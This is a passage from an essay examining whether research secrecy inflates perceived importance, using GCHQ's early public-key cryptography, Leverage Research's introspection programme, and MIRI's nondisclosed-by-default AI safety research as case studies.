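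Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined from Cambridge, solved the problem in about half an hour in 1973. His method relied on the fact that it's easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. His friend Malcolm Williamson found the idea so implausible that he spent five hours looking for a flaw and came up with a different method instead. A later and simpler version of Williamson's method works even with tiny numbers. Suppose that Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 4, divides 3⁴ by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 13. Bob secretly picks 6, does the same with 3⁶ and sends her 15. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again:

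$$15^4\equiv 13^6\equiv 16 \pmod{17}$$

Both now have the number 16, which they never sent, and can use it as a key. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 13 and 15, but would need to work out one of the secret powers. If the numbers are large enough, nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Academic researchers soon made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work.

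| Idea | Written up inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | 1976 |
| Method based on prime factors (now called RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Simple key exchange (now called Diffie-Hellman) | August 1976 | November 1976 |
| Digital signatures, which show who sent a message | Not found | 1976 |

GCHQ's staff recognised that Ellis's idea was clever. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, that the experts management consulted had confirmed Ellis's proof and admired it but couldn't see how to use it. When Cocks found a method, strangers came up to congratulate him, but computers were still too slow to make it useful. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that two people with small computers would still need about five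 minutes to agree on a key of 1,600 bits.

In the same note, Williamson wrote that he now doubted the whole theory, because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. This was a reasonable worry, and he pointed out that nobody had proved ordinary encryption secure either. But his doubt is a strong counterexample to the view that secrecy makes people overvalue their own ideas. Three months later, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet are based on the ideas in their paper.

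When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to block it by revealing its own earlier work on public-key cryptography. Senior managers overruled him, and Singh reports that they were beginning to regret it by the early 1980s. Diffie heard a rumour about the work and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did." In 1996 a buyer paid $200 million for the company that sold RSA products. GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

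Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. An army can send keys down its chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. Businesses and private individuals routinely do need to, and they also need to know who signed a message. The British saw the military use of their invention but missed this much larger civilian one. Schneier goes too far, though, when he says they didn't see the invention as an answer to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis says he started with that problem.

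Secrecy wasn't the only reason GCHQ saw few uses for public-key encryption. Slow computers and a military customer would have limited its view even if its staff had been free to talk. But the academics had slow computers too, and they saw more uses because they were thinking about different users. A banker or a computer scientist who heard about Cocks's method in 1973 might have suggested uses that GCHQ had missed.

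The GCHQ case disproves the claim that secrecy always inflates an idea's importance. It's compatible with the weaker claim that people who keep an idea secret lose the outsiders who would correct their opinion of it, whether that opinion is too high or too low. Secrecy kept Teller's listeners from hearing a public rebuttal and GCHQ's managers from finding other customers for the idea. GCHQ may also have escaped the secrecy heuristic because nearly all its work was secret, so a top-secret stamp couldn't make one idea seem special.

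### Short wars and long habits

In 1989 the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued in an essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that secrecy strengthens a research system for a while and then weakens it. A country that suddenly goes to war can recruit scientists who learned their habits in open research. They still argue freely, and the emergency discourages them from using secrecy for their own advancement. Kantrowitz thought these habits fade if the secrecy continues for decades. Managers find that they can hide waste and bad decisions, and they do the same on their next project.

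He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from errors that powerful people cherish because their money or reputation depends on them. In open science, opponents fight over cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, he argued, the side with more political strength usually wins. The X-ray laser programme fits this argument fairly well. Livermore quickly corrected its measurements of the laser's power, but the lab's director twice discouraged written corrections to its founder's forecasts.

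GCHQ fits Kantrowitz's argument less well. It had been secret for about 25 years when Ellis proved his theorem, and its staff then found the two main methods of public-key cryptography before anyone outside. Ellis thought that closed communities of cryptographers gave their members enough professional contact to keep up the quality of their work. Kantrowitz might have replied that GCHQ depended on open science, even though its own work stayed secret. Ellis read every scientific journal he could find, and Cocks had learned number theory at Cambridge.

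Kantrowitz's essay contains few examples and no measurements. To test his claim about gradual decay, someone would need to compare a secret organisation's performance across several decades and allow for changes in its budget and tasks. Many private companies have also developed products in secret for decades without any obvious decline, which his claim does not easily explain. But companies can learn from their sales when they are wrong.

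In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported on American government secrecy. It concluded that officials classified far too much, and that they could protect the most important secrets better if they kept fewer. Moynihan pointed out that officials had marked information top secret about 400,000 times in 1995, counting documents that repeated existing secrets. Top secret information is defined as information whose release would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

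When officials classify this much, a "secret" label is weak evidence of importance, as it is in a research community that hides nearly everything. The commission didn't measure whether officials trusted the label anyway.

### Which secrets become public

Three cases can't show how often secrecy misleads people, especially since each became public for a different reason. The X-ray laser dispute became known because a senior scientist complained and opponents of the programme published the details. The remote viewing research was disclosed because the CIA needed an outside review, and GCHQ's invention was disclosed after other people had made it famous. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once there is no further benefit in keeping it. The public is therefore unlikely to hear about a secret method that still works well.

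Uneven disclosure could make secret research look much worse than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 secret programmes and that people badly overrate 10 of them. If the public hears about half of those 10 and one in twenty of the other 90, it will know of about 5 overrated programmes and 4 or 5 sound ones. About half of the known programmes will then be overrated, compared with 10% of all programmes.

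Some successes of secret research eventually become public. In 1994 the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith disclosed that his team had known since 1974 about a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which academics published only around 1990. The team had designed a widely used cipher to resist the attack and had kept the attack secret at the request of the National Security Agency. As a result, this success was missing from the public record for two decades.

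The opposite bias is also possible, because a failed programme that nobody complains about can stay secret indefinitely, and its managers have reason to want that. A 1982 executive order barred American officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, which suggests that some were tempted to do so. Without a list of all secret programmes, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

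The Manhattan Project is the best-known case in which people judged the importance of a secret correctly. Its scientists believed they were working on a weapon that could decide a war, and when they tested it in 1945, they showed that they were right about its power. They were less accurate about their rivals, whose progress they had no way of checking. Many of them had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but in late 1944 investigators who followed the Allied armies into Europe found that the German programme was nowhere near building one.

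## Leverage Research, 2011–2019

Leverage Research, an American non-profit that tried to improve the world by finding out how people think, adopted strict secrecy rules without any government requiring them. Its founder, Geoff Anders, had studied philosophy at graduate school. In 2008 he devised Connection Theory, a general theory of how people form beliefs and choose actions. In January 2011 he started Leverage with others from the effective altruism and rationality communities.

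In its own history of the project, Leverage Research (2023) reports that it peaked at 45 people and took about 140 person-years of work and $3.8 million, not counting its for-profit offshoots. Researchers mostly chose their own topics. They explored widely at first, and they dropped work on general AI because it seemed too risky. From 2014 they concentrated on psychology, especially training that might make people more capable. They hoped that as they understood people better, they would become more capable themselves, and so understand people better still.

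In 2017 some of Leverage's researchers began trying to reproduce surprising effects that energy healers and similar practitioners seemed to have on people. According to a 2022 Leverage working paper, they concluded that people's expectations, which they called intentions, shape nonverbal communication. Leverage says this "intention research" widened the divisions between its teams and seemed to harm some of the researchers. Anders dissolved the project in June 2019 and gave people a month's notice. Leverage also blames the closure on inexperienced managers and teams that had drifted apart. A smaller organisation with the same name now studies the history of science and publishes its work.

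In 2021, Leverage ran its own inquiry into former members' experiences. It found that most had been positive, but that three to five of the roughly 45 people had had very negative ones. Leverage acknowledged in its report that some of those who declined to talk may have had the worst experiences. The mistakes it listed included disdain for conventional wisdom and a lack of public engagement.

### Danger, time and disputed rules

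Leverage adopted a policy of partial secrecy in April 2012, fifteen months after it opened. According to its own history, the policy was meant to prevent misuse of the research and to protect people's privacy. Nobody at Leverage knew how hard it would be to start a self-improvement loop in people, or how powerful one might become, and they worried that someone might use new psychological techniques to do harm.

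Researchers can be cautious in this way without believing that the loop will work. Leverage also says that it relaxed the policy as it came to understand the risks, and that it now considers the subject broadly safe to explore, partly because self-improvement is so difficult. If that is right, its researchers, unlike Millidge's secretive acquaintances, lowered their estimate of the danger largely through their own work.

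People disagree about how strict Leverage's publication rules were. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous LessWrong post from September 2021, says that members signed an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything. Its author, who was friends with several members, knew of one who was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. A former employee, also anonymous, replied that the agreement was looser than ones they had signed at ordinary companies, and that it allowed personal blogs and let people share techniques piecemeal. The rules may have changed over time, but in both accounts researchers needed permission to publish Leverage's research.

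Danger may not have been the main reason Leverage shared so little of its research. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined as its spokesperson in 2019, wrote that year that some research had seemed dangerous to share, but that the obstacle was often time. *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (Kaufman, 2022) quotes her explanation that the team wanted to cover as much ground as possible and that unusual research takes a long time to explain. Explaining it also became harder the longer the researchers waited, because they kept building on ideas that outsiders had never heard of. Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, wrote that the work moved too fast for anyone to follow unless they were closely involved.

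A finding that goes unpublished because nobody had time to write it up gets no outside criticism, just like one withheld as dangerous. But a lack of time gives people no reason to think the finding is powerful, so it shouldn't trigger the secrecy heuristic. Much of Leverage's failure to publish is therefore better evidence about the loss of outside criticism than about whether labeling ideas secret makes them seem valuable.

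Even people inside Leverage had trouble finding some of its research, and colleagues can't criticize work they haven't read. When Leverage later wrote a report on its argument-mapping work, staff had to reconstruct the work from memories, interviews and more than forty documents. One researcher studied the history of psychology and never passed on the results, so the institute still doesn't have them. Joe Corabi, a philosophy professor who volunteered for Leverage, spent a lot of time on a project about intelligence amplification and thought hardly anyone had read it, though he later said he might have been wrong.

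### "The only real shot at saving the world"

According to the anonymous post, people at Leverage told one another that theirs was the only organisation with a plan that could work, and "the only real shot at saving the world". The post adds that many of them considered Anders one of the best theorists alive. It describes the aim as taking over American or global government to coordinate humanity better. Jordan Alexander, who read the plan during a 2016 summer programme that Leverage helped run, remembered a milder version, in which Leverage would train capable people with good values, who would then take up important positions and act independently.

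In October 2021 a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published an essay about her time at Leverage. She uses the term "rarity narrative" for a group's story that it, or its leader, is almost uniquely able to do something vital. Leverage accepts that her bad experiences were genuine but disputes much of the substance of her account. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader responded to the claim that Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived by asking what his major breakthroughs were. The reader knew Anders as a very smart and nimble reasoner but couldn't name any breakthroughs. The reader thought that if members did rank him that highly and were wrong, Leverage had probably misjudged other things it spent a lot of time thinking about.

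The former employee who defended the secrecy agreement rejected this whole account. They said they had never believed, or felt pressure to believe, that Leverage was the only group with a workable plan or that Anders was among the world's best theorists. They admired MIRI and gave money to other organisations while working at Leverage. They had hoped for large, fast gains from the training and found it useful but unspectacular. Another former employee said their own experience was broadly similar. Olli Payne, who spent time with members before joining an affiliated company in August 2019, said that people used "world-saving" as a deliberately campy phrase and never fully agreed on how to save the world.

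These denials are mostly about what one person believed. A commenter who had visited Leverage in 2014 asked the former employee a different question, whether many colleagues had said such things anyway. The post's author had shown the draft to at least three former members, who said it matched their experience, and later suggested that experiences varied by team and period. In a group of 45 people with no strong central organisation, one team could easily have had a rarity narrative while another simply did its research.

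Cathleen's essay may be better evidence than the anonymous post, because she was defending Leverage. In the passages Kaufman quotes, she says many members came away believing they had found accurate and groundbreaking theories of the mind. She thought it remarkable that a few untrained people had discovered so much in a few years, and took it as a sign of Anders's unusual ability to design research. So at least one insider thought very highly of the group's findings and its founder, though whether she was right to depends on how good the findings were.

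### The findings

*Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (Anders, 2024) describes what the psychology programme claims to have found between 2012 and 2019. In charting, the programme's main method, a researcher starts by asking someone what they do and what is good about it. If the person goes to conferences to meet people, the researcher asks what is good about meeting people, and continues until the answers reach a goal that seems to serve no further goal. The researcher draws the answers as a diagram, which can have several hundred boxes.

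Researchers used a technique called belief reporting to find out what people really believed. A person says a sentence aloud while intending to tell the truth, and notices whether it comes out smoothly or meets inner resistance. The researchers then used the chart to predict how new information would change the person's beliefs and behaviour, and checked whether their predictions were right.

Anders writes that six simple rules describe most or all of the human mind, and that his researchers never found an exception. He says people could become substantially smarter by changing their beliefs. He also says that people constantly communicate without words, at least as expressively as in speech, and that some researchers learned to read others' beliefs by touch or from a distance. He suggests this could explain uncanny coincidences, since people may in effect already know each other's schedules.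 If these claims were true, they would be among the greatest discoveries in psychology.

The report concedes that Leverage's old data can't provide solid enough evidence for such claims, and it invites other researchers to test them. But it also tells those researchers that they will find apparent counterexamples which, on brief examination, will turn out not to be counterexamples. A researcher who expects this could dismiss a real counterexample after only a brief look.

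A more serious problem with the method is that, according to Anders, investigators could sometimes change what a person reported believing just by changing their own intention. If so, a belief report that matches the chart may only reflect what the investigator expected to hear. When two people's readings of someone's mind disagreed, researchers looked for a concept stuck in one reader's attention and removed it, and the readings then became more alike. But readings can also become more alike because the readers have learned to make the same mistakes, as with the reviewer in the thousand-idea example who shares the author's view.

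A simple blind test would avoid most of this. The reader and the subject would sit in separate rooms, the subject would think about one of five topics picked at random, and the reader would say which it was. Over twenty rounds, someone guessing would average four right answers and would get nine or more about 1% of the time. The report describes no such test, although Leverage could have run one in an afternoon without telling anyone. Its researchers checked their readings by asking the subject, by comparing them with the subject's chart, or by trying to change the subject's behaviour. The last is the best check, but people often change when someone pays close attention to them and expects them to change, even if the theory is wrong.

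### Kaufman's diagnosis and the bet

Kaufman had visited Leverage for one evening in 2014. He read its early paper on Connection Theory and the four reports on its older research that Anders released in 2020 and 2021, and found nothing to support Cathleen's view of the discoveries. He wrote that good results can go unpublished for many reasons, but that Leverage had most likely made no discoveries on that scale.

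He then tried to explain why its members thought otherwise. Connection Theory got a poor reception, so they stopped seeing publication as a way to get useful feedback. They lived and worked together, and their habits and shared ideas drifted away from everybody else's. Soon they felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge the work. Giving up outside feedback let them move faster, but they could no longer tell whether their findings were new or valuable, and they spent years on work that was neither.

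Kaufman thinks people without good feedback very often do useless work and believe it is useful. He didn't think Leverage's researchers were poor thinkers, and he had the same worry about AI safety research around 2015. Many published findings in psychology failed when others repeated the experiments, and he blames this replication crisis on researchers who wrongly thought they had meaningful feedback. Those psychologists had journals and reviewers, so by Kaufman's account, publishing wouldn't necessarily have kept Leverage from the same mistake.

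Kaufman and Anders turned their disagreement into a bet. Anders wins if, by 1 October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on its pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who have never worked there. The loser gives $100 to a charity of the winner's choice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Kaufman's example of research that launched a field, had 1,644 citations after six years, so 100 in ten years is a low bar for a great discovery.

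Because citations measure attention rather than truth, Anders could win the bet if a hundred critics cited the paper to disagree with it, or lose if psychologists ignored a true finding because the method looked odd. Still, Millidge complained that people who doubt a secret idea have no way to bet against it, and here someone found a way, though only because Leverage had started publishing.

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe replied to Kaufman that the researchers did have feedback, from their own experiences, their teammates, and the people they taught and coached. Like the commenters who brought up the Manhattan Project, she argued that a group can do great research with little outside contact, and she added the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin as an example. But aircraft designers can see whether their aircraft flies, whatever they believe about the design. Several people who tried Leverage's techniques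 said they helped. When a coaching client feels better, that is some evidence that the coaching helped, but much weaker evidence that the theory behind it is true.

Hesketh-Rowe agreed that Leverage had communicated too little with outsiders. She said her reasons had nothing to do with research feedback, but one of them resembles Kaufman's argument. She wrote that if a group accepts criticism only in its own language, blind spots can easily persist until it is too late.

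Leverage did teach outsiders one of its techniques, goal factoring, in which people draw a diagram linking the things they do to the aims those things serve. Anders taught it in November 2012 at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, and some people there remembered it as Leverage's invention. Years later, a commenter on the anonymous post pointed out that the centre's own staff had taught a version that May, before Anders attended any of its workshops. Another commenter had learned something similar from Anders in 2011. The two groups may well have thought of it independently. Outsiders found the technique useful enough to adopt, and could argue about who had it first, because Anders had taught it to them. They could not adopt or debate the hundreds of models and techniques that Leverage says it developed later and mostly kept to itself.

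### Which came first

The order of events helps to show whether Leverage's secrecy produced its sense of importance. These dates come from Leverage Research and Kaufman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Anders devises Connection Theory |
| Early 2011 | Researchers suggest a human self-improvement loop |
| January 2012 | Anders introduces Leverage on LessWrong, and many readers doubt Connection Theory |
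| April 2012 | Partial secrecy begins |
| September 2012 | A critic publishes a longer attack on the theory |
| 2013 | Leverage drops its paper on the theory from its website |
| April 2014 | Another critic attacks the paper, and an employee replies that it is obsolete |
| June 2016 | Leverage asks the Internet Archive to exclude its old web pages |

At the start, a belief in the work's importance led to secrecy. Leverage's members already hoped to transform human abilities, and they decided to keep some of the work secret because they thought it might succeed. The policy also began three months after the cool reception on LessWrong. Leverage doesn't connect the two, but a poor public reception gives a group another reason to prefer privacy.

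Secrecy could still have sustained the belief once it existed, and Leverage's explanation of its members' optimism gives this some support. Leverage says that in the early years their confidence came partly from the hopeful communities they had belonged to, and that later it came more and more from inside the group, because the research seemed to be working and people seemed to be improving. Kaufman's diagnosis would predict this shift, but a group whose research really was working would give the same explanation.

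The 2014 exchange shows how silence can weaken criticism. The critic objected that a paper Leverage had already withdrawn counted doubtful predictions as successes. The employee could fairly say that the group had moved on, but outsiders had nothing newer to criticise. The group also hadn't entirely moved on, since Anders describes several of the rules in his 2024 report as reformulations of rules from Connection Theory.

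Leverage says that it relaxed its secrecy over time and that its team was still optimistic in the project's later years. This fits badly with the idea that secrecy itself made the work seem important, because looser rules should then have lowered members' opinion of their findings a little. Lost contact with outsiders explains the optimism better, since a researcher who is free to talk may still have nobody outside who can follow the work. But Leverage gave this account in retrospect, without dating the looser rules or describing whether optimism rose or fell, so it could have left out a small drop.

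Several other features of Leverage could have inflated its opinion of itself even without secrecy, and Anders is an obvious candidate. The organisation's history credits him with finding compelling narratives, recruiting people and raising money. Until 2019 most of the money came from a few technology entrepreneurs who believed in the mission, the team or him, so Leverage didn't have to persuade sceptics. Corabi, who had known Anders since graduate school, also thought that he had unusual insights and might lead an organisation that dramatically improved the world. He formed that opinion from their conversations and Anders's philosophical work before he began volunteering, so Leverage's secrecy can't have caused it. However, Corabi and the former employee both describe a decentralised organisation in which people other than Anders ran most of the projects.

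Housing probably mattered less. The anonymous post says that perhaps half the members lived in a building that Leverage ran, and that Leverage especially encouraged newcomers to move in. The former employee lived there at first and later moved out, and nobody seemed to mind. People who live with their colleagues have less time for outsiders who might disagree with the group, but plenty of groups share a house without coming to believe that they alone can save the world. One commenter, for example, had spent seven months at a hotel for effective altruists and found it very unlike a cult.

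The training sessions could have done more damage. According to the post, Leverage expected paid members to have regular sessions with a trainer who acted as both manager and therapist. A member who doubted the group's mission would then have had to discuss those doubts with someone who judged their work and might treat the doubts as a psychological problem. The former employee says that training was optional, that people chose their own trainers, and that trainers didn't evaluate performance, though two smaller teams may have worked differently. If the post is right about only those teams, their members still had a strong reason to keep doubts to themselves. The inquiry's list of mistakes also includes relying too much on psychological solutions.

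Ambition may be the strongest alternative to secrecy as an explanation for inflated importance at Leverage, because Leverage selected for ambition. It looked for people who would persist in the face of opposition, and it asked them to take as much responsibility for the world's problems as they could. Such people are less likely to give up when outsiders criticise them, whether or not the outsiders are right. One of the six rules of Leverage's own psychology is that people always believe they will achieve their most basic goals, and Anders lists this as a cause of irrational belief. If the rule were true, people whose basic goal was to save the world would overrate their plan for doing it even if they published all of it.

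Hostility from outside had the same effect. The former employee received hate mail and called neighbouring communities' reaction the worst part of the job. Hesketh-Rowe wrote that staff sometimes felt attacked, became defensive and perhaps withdrew. The hostility was partly a result of secrecy, because Leverage's rules for handling information produced what its history calls an "extremely confusing pattern of communication", which made outsiders suspicious.

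Comparing Leverage with similar groups would help to separate these causes. One commenter on the anonymous post, who had never worked at Leverage, said that many organisations in effective altruism and the rationality community were also secretive and thought they were saving the world. After reading Curzi's essay, the commenter added that it described things they had never encountered elsewhere. Jessica Taylor saw more resemblance between Leverage and MIRI, where she had worked. If other groups were equally secretive but had a more modest opinion of themselves, something besides secrecy must have led Leverage to think itself more important. Nobody has measured how secretive these groups were or how important they thought they were.

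Leverage's years since 2019 can be roughly compared with its earlier ones. It now tries to explain its work to the public, and in 2021 it limited most donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, so that it wouldn't grow faster than the public's understanding of what it does. Yet the claims in Anders's 2024 report are as large as any Cathleen described. Publishing hasn't humbled him so far, just as it didn't humble the parapsychologists in Hyman's history. But it may not have brought him much criticism either. Kaufman looked for public discussion of the four earlier reports and found none.

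## Secret research at MIRI and at AI companies

MIRI, where Jessica Taylor had worked, adopted its secrecy policy while Leverage was still running. MIRI published its reasons at the time and announced two years later that its main secret project had largely failed.

### Nondisclosed by default

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that the institute had recently made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

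MIRI thought that nobody yet understood concepts such as "optimization" well enough to state precisely what makes advanced AI hard to control. Its researchers tried to replace these vague concepts with exact ones, but couldn't predict what else a new concept might make possible. MIRI illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. This limits the error in a calculation but never speeds it up. If MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should share them as widely as possible. By contrast, probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it isn't enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph. Because MIRI couldn't tell which kind of insight it would find, it chose to delay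 publication, perhaps for a very long time.

This argument doesn't require anyone to believe that a particular idea is powerful. Because MIRI hid most of its work by default, a new employee could infer little about an idea from its being secret. MIRI was also modest about its current research, calling most of it "a form of rambling" and comparing it at best to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. It saw little point in showing outsiders work at that stage.

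MIRI's most original reason for secrecy was that it helps people think. Its researchers knew that an idea about safety might also help someone build more powerful AI, so they tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked through. MIRI worried that these might include most of the deep insights it was looking for. It tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and brainstormed more widely.

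The policy was therefore meant to make people more open with their colleagues. The researcher with the training trick tells nobody and runs no experiment. At MIRI she could have told a colleague immediately and worried about publication later, which would have given her at least one critic.

There is little evidence that this works. Researchers said they thought more freely, but MIRI didn't report whether the ideas they had in closed rooms were any better. Retreats also differ from ordinary work in other ways. Two years later, MIRI wrote that small retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and suspected that much of the energy came from their novelty and short length.

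MIRI listed five drawbacks of the policy: it would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, speed up other people's work, get outside feedback and raise money, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. It expected to feel the full effect of most of these. Although MIRI foresaw the loss of outside feedback, it didn't mention that its staff might come to overrate their ideas.

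MIRI may have thought that the work itself would reveal mistakes. In the recruitment section of the same post, it promises increasingly practical computer science with clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" (whether a program's parts fit together in a way the computer accepts). Such feedback would catch many mistakes, but a program can pass every check and still be useless for making AI safe.

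MIRI saw itself as unusual before its secrecy policy could have had that effect. In its 2018 post, it called itself "a focal point of one of those rare scientifically exciting points in history". It was also already somewhat isolated. MIRI wrote that most people in the field looked at its researchers a little strangely when they got excited about their results, and that secrecy would have had much greater drawbacks if others had shared its questions. Part of the insularity that critics blame on secrecy therefore existed before the policy, and it reduced those drawbacks.

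### The verdict in 2020

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports what happened to the research it began in 2017. The main secret project tried to find new foundations for AI that people could reliably control, without using the methods behind today's machine learning. In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

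Soares didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He didn't list secrecy, but it could have contributed to the first and third, since an outsider might have noticed a bad experiment or a weak theory. Because the work is still secret, other researchers can't check this or learn what went wrong.

MIRI's leaders gave up on the project after about three years, apparently without outside pressure, and said so publicly. This counts against the critics' view, because if secrecy had made them badly overrate the project, they might have kept going for much longer. American intelligence agencies paid for remote viewing research for more than twenty years, until outsiders recommended closing it. MIRI's leaders also didn't need more contact with the wider world to change course. During the pandemic many of the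 researchers had moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked together. MIRI credited this arrangement with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, and called the decision to move away from the 2017 research the biggest of these changes.

MIRI said, however, that it was still just as pessimistic about other people's research and that its next projects probably wouldn't resemble what was popular elsewhere. This is consistent, because the failure of one approach doesn't make the others work. But MIRI's leaders had just learned that they could be wrong about which approach was promising, and that was some reason to trust their low opinion of the alternatives a little less.

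MIRI hadn't had the expected trouble raising money either. It listed about $6.4 million in donations for 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. A group with one large, sympathetic funder doesn't have to persuade many people who can't see its work.

### Colleagues who couldn't ask

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes the period before the policy. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017. She writes that in early 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about those projects. MIRI told its researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might have to admit it. Instead, they were to describe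 their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

Soares, the executive in question, remembered it differently. He said that various researchers had wanted to do closed research and then got stuck on how much to keep private, including whether a project could reveal who was working on it. He had told them to come to him if they had trouble, so they could stop arguing about privacy and get back to work. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result. She added that in a recent conversation Yudkowsky hadn't disputed that it had once been the policy.

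Both accounts mention a worry about revealing who was on a project, and both describe Soares as the go-between. They differ on who wanted the rule and how binding it was. A commenter suggested that many researchers may have preferred silence because it was simpler than remembering exactly what they could say. That could be true of some of them even if Taylor is right that the rule was compulsory.

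Taylor also argued that the rule was badly designed. It concealed only who was working on something secret, and nobody could learn how to build advanced AI from that. She suggested that MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. This would have protected the content of the research just as well, unless somebody could guess the subject from the researchers' names, but colleagues still couldn't have pointed out flaws in work they hadn't seen. Under either rule, researchers depended on Soares to notice when two projects overlapped or when one person had already tried what another was planning, while the physicists at Los Alamos and the staff at Oak Ridge had nobody to do this for them.

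In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor complained more generally that MIRI asked staff and donors to make sacrifices because of its extraordinary potential, but withheld information they could have used to judge that potential, saying the information was dangerous. She complained that it also withheld what they would have needed to judge the danger. A trusted outsider with full access could judge both. Taylor was an employee with a master's degree in the subject, and she says she still couldn't see enough to decide.

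Her clearest example is a conversation about AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. She recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build it were probably already public, and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. He wouldn't give her any hints, she says, because he considered that dangerous. She took this to mean that he already knew of a workable design, and she came to believe that MIRI was asking her to pretend to have such knowledge too, in order to join an inner circle.

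Soares denied claiming any of this. He recalled that Taylor had been arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes, and that he had replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, researchers had already published the missing insights and somebody only had to assemble them. Taylor edited her post to record his denial but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

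If Soares is right, the exchange shows how a secretive workplace can make its work seem more important than it is without anyone intending it. He made a remark about what nobody could rule out, and his listener, who knew that her employer kept dangerous secrets, thought he was claiming to have one. In an ordinary laboratory she would probably have asked him what he meant. If Taylor is right, a leader hinted at knowledge that he didn't have and that no one could ask him to produce. In both versions, someone inside MIRI believed for a time that MIRI was far closer to building AGI than it was.

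Taylor pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without giving it away. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians kept their methods secret and used them to win public contests in which each side set problems for the other. She complained that people at MIRI who hinted at superior knowledge didn't use it to win bets or arguments. Such contests wouldn't suit every secret, since using a working AGI to win an argument would be reckless. But somebody who understands AI unusually well should be able to predict something about it that others can't.

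Soares described many of Taylor's claims as "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Another commenter thought that any given summary she made of a conversation probably misstated what the other person had meant. Taylor accepted several corrections and noted that nobody remembers events from years earlier perfectly. Much of the argument was about what caused a mental health crisis she had a few months after leaving MIRI. She thought that MIRI's secrecy had contributed, while the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander mostly blamed a circle of friends who were hostile to MIRI. The disagreement matters a great deal for judging MIRI as an employer, but neither explanation establishes what the secrecy rules were or whether they made research seem more important.

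Taylor had a low opinion of the secret research. She wrote in the discussion that MIRI had published far fewer good papers since 2017, and that she didn't believe its private work was as good as its earlier public work. She admitted that disillusionment might have coloured this view, and she hadn't seen most of the private work. Her case shows that people who haven't seen secret research may take the secrecy as a sign that the work has little value.

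### When a rarity narrative is true

Taylor recognised the rarity narratives in Curzi's essay about Leverage, and wrote her first post in response to the essay. She recalls that the task at MIRI was to develop a complete formal theory of safe AI before the rest of the world built AGI, which leaders expected in less than 20 years. People said MIRI could work this fast because it was "actually trying" and others weren't. Several said the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.

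She thinks such stories can make a group more insular, because its members treat themselves as the only relevant people and stop learning from anyone else, living or dead. The stories can also focus attention on a few special individuals and push people to attempt things beyond their abilities, or pretend to. She experienced these effects herself.

Even so, Taylor doesn't think people should oppose rarity narratives in general. Somebody has to try very hard things, and whoever succeeds will be special. The small group of physicists who developed quantum mechanics had an enormous effect on history, and they would have been right to say that few others could do their work. Taylor has a rarity narrative about her own work, though she doesn't usually promote it. She objects to groups that claim to be special while handling information badly, because they ask for more money and control than they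 can use well.

She suggests testing these narratives by comparing a great thinker's public output with what you have learned from other public sources, and by following the citations to see where the ideas came from. This is good advice for a thinker who publishes, but it fails for a group whose best work is supposed to be secret, because its members can always reply that the public work is unrepresentative. MIRI said this about its own public work in 2020, probably with good reason, since it kept most of its research private.

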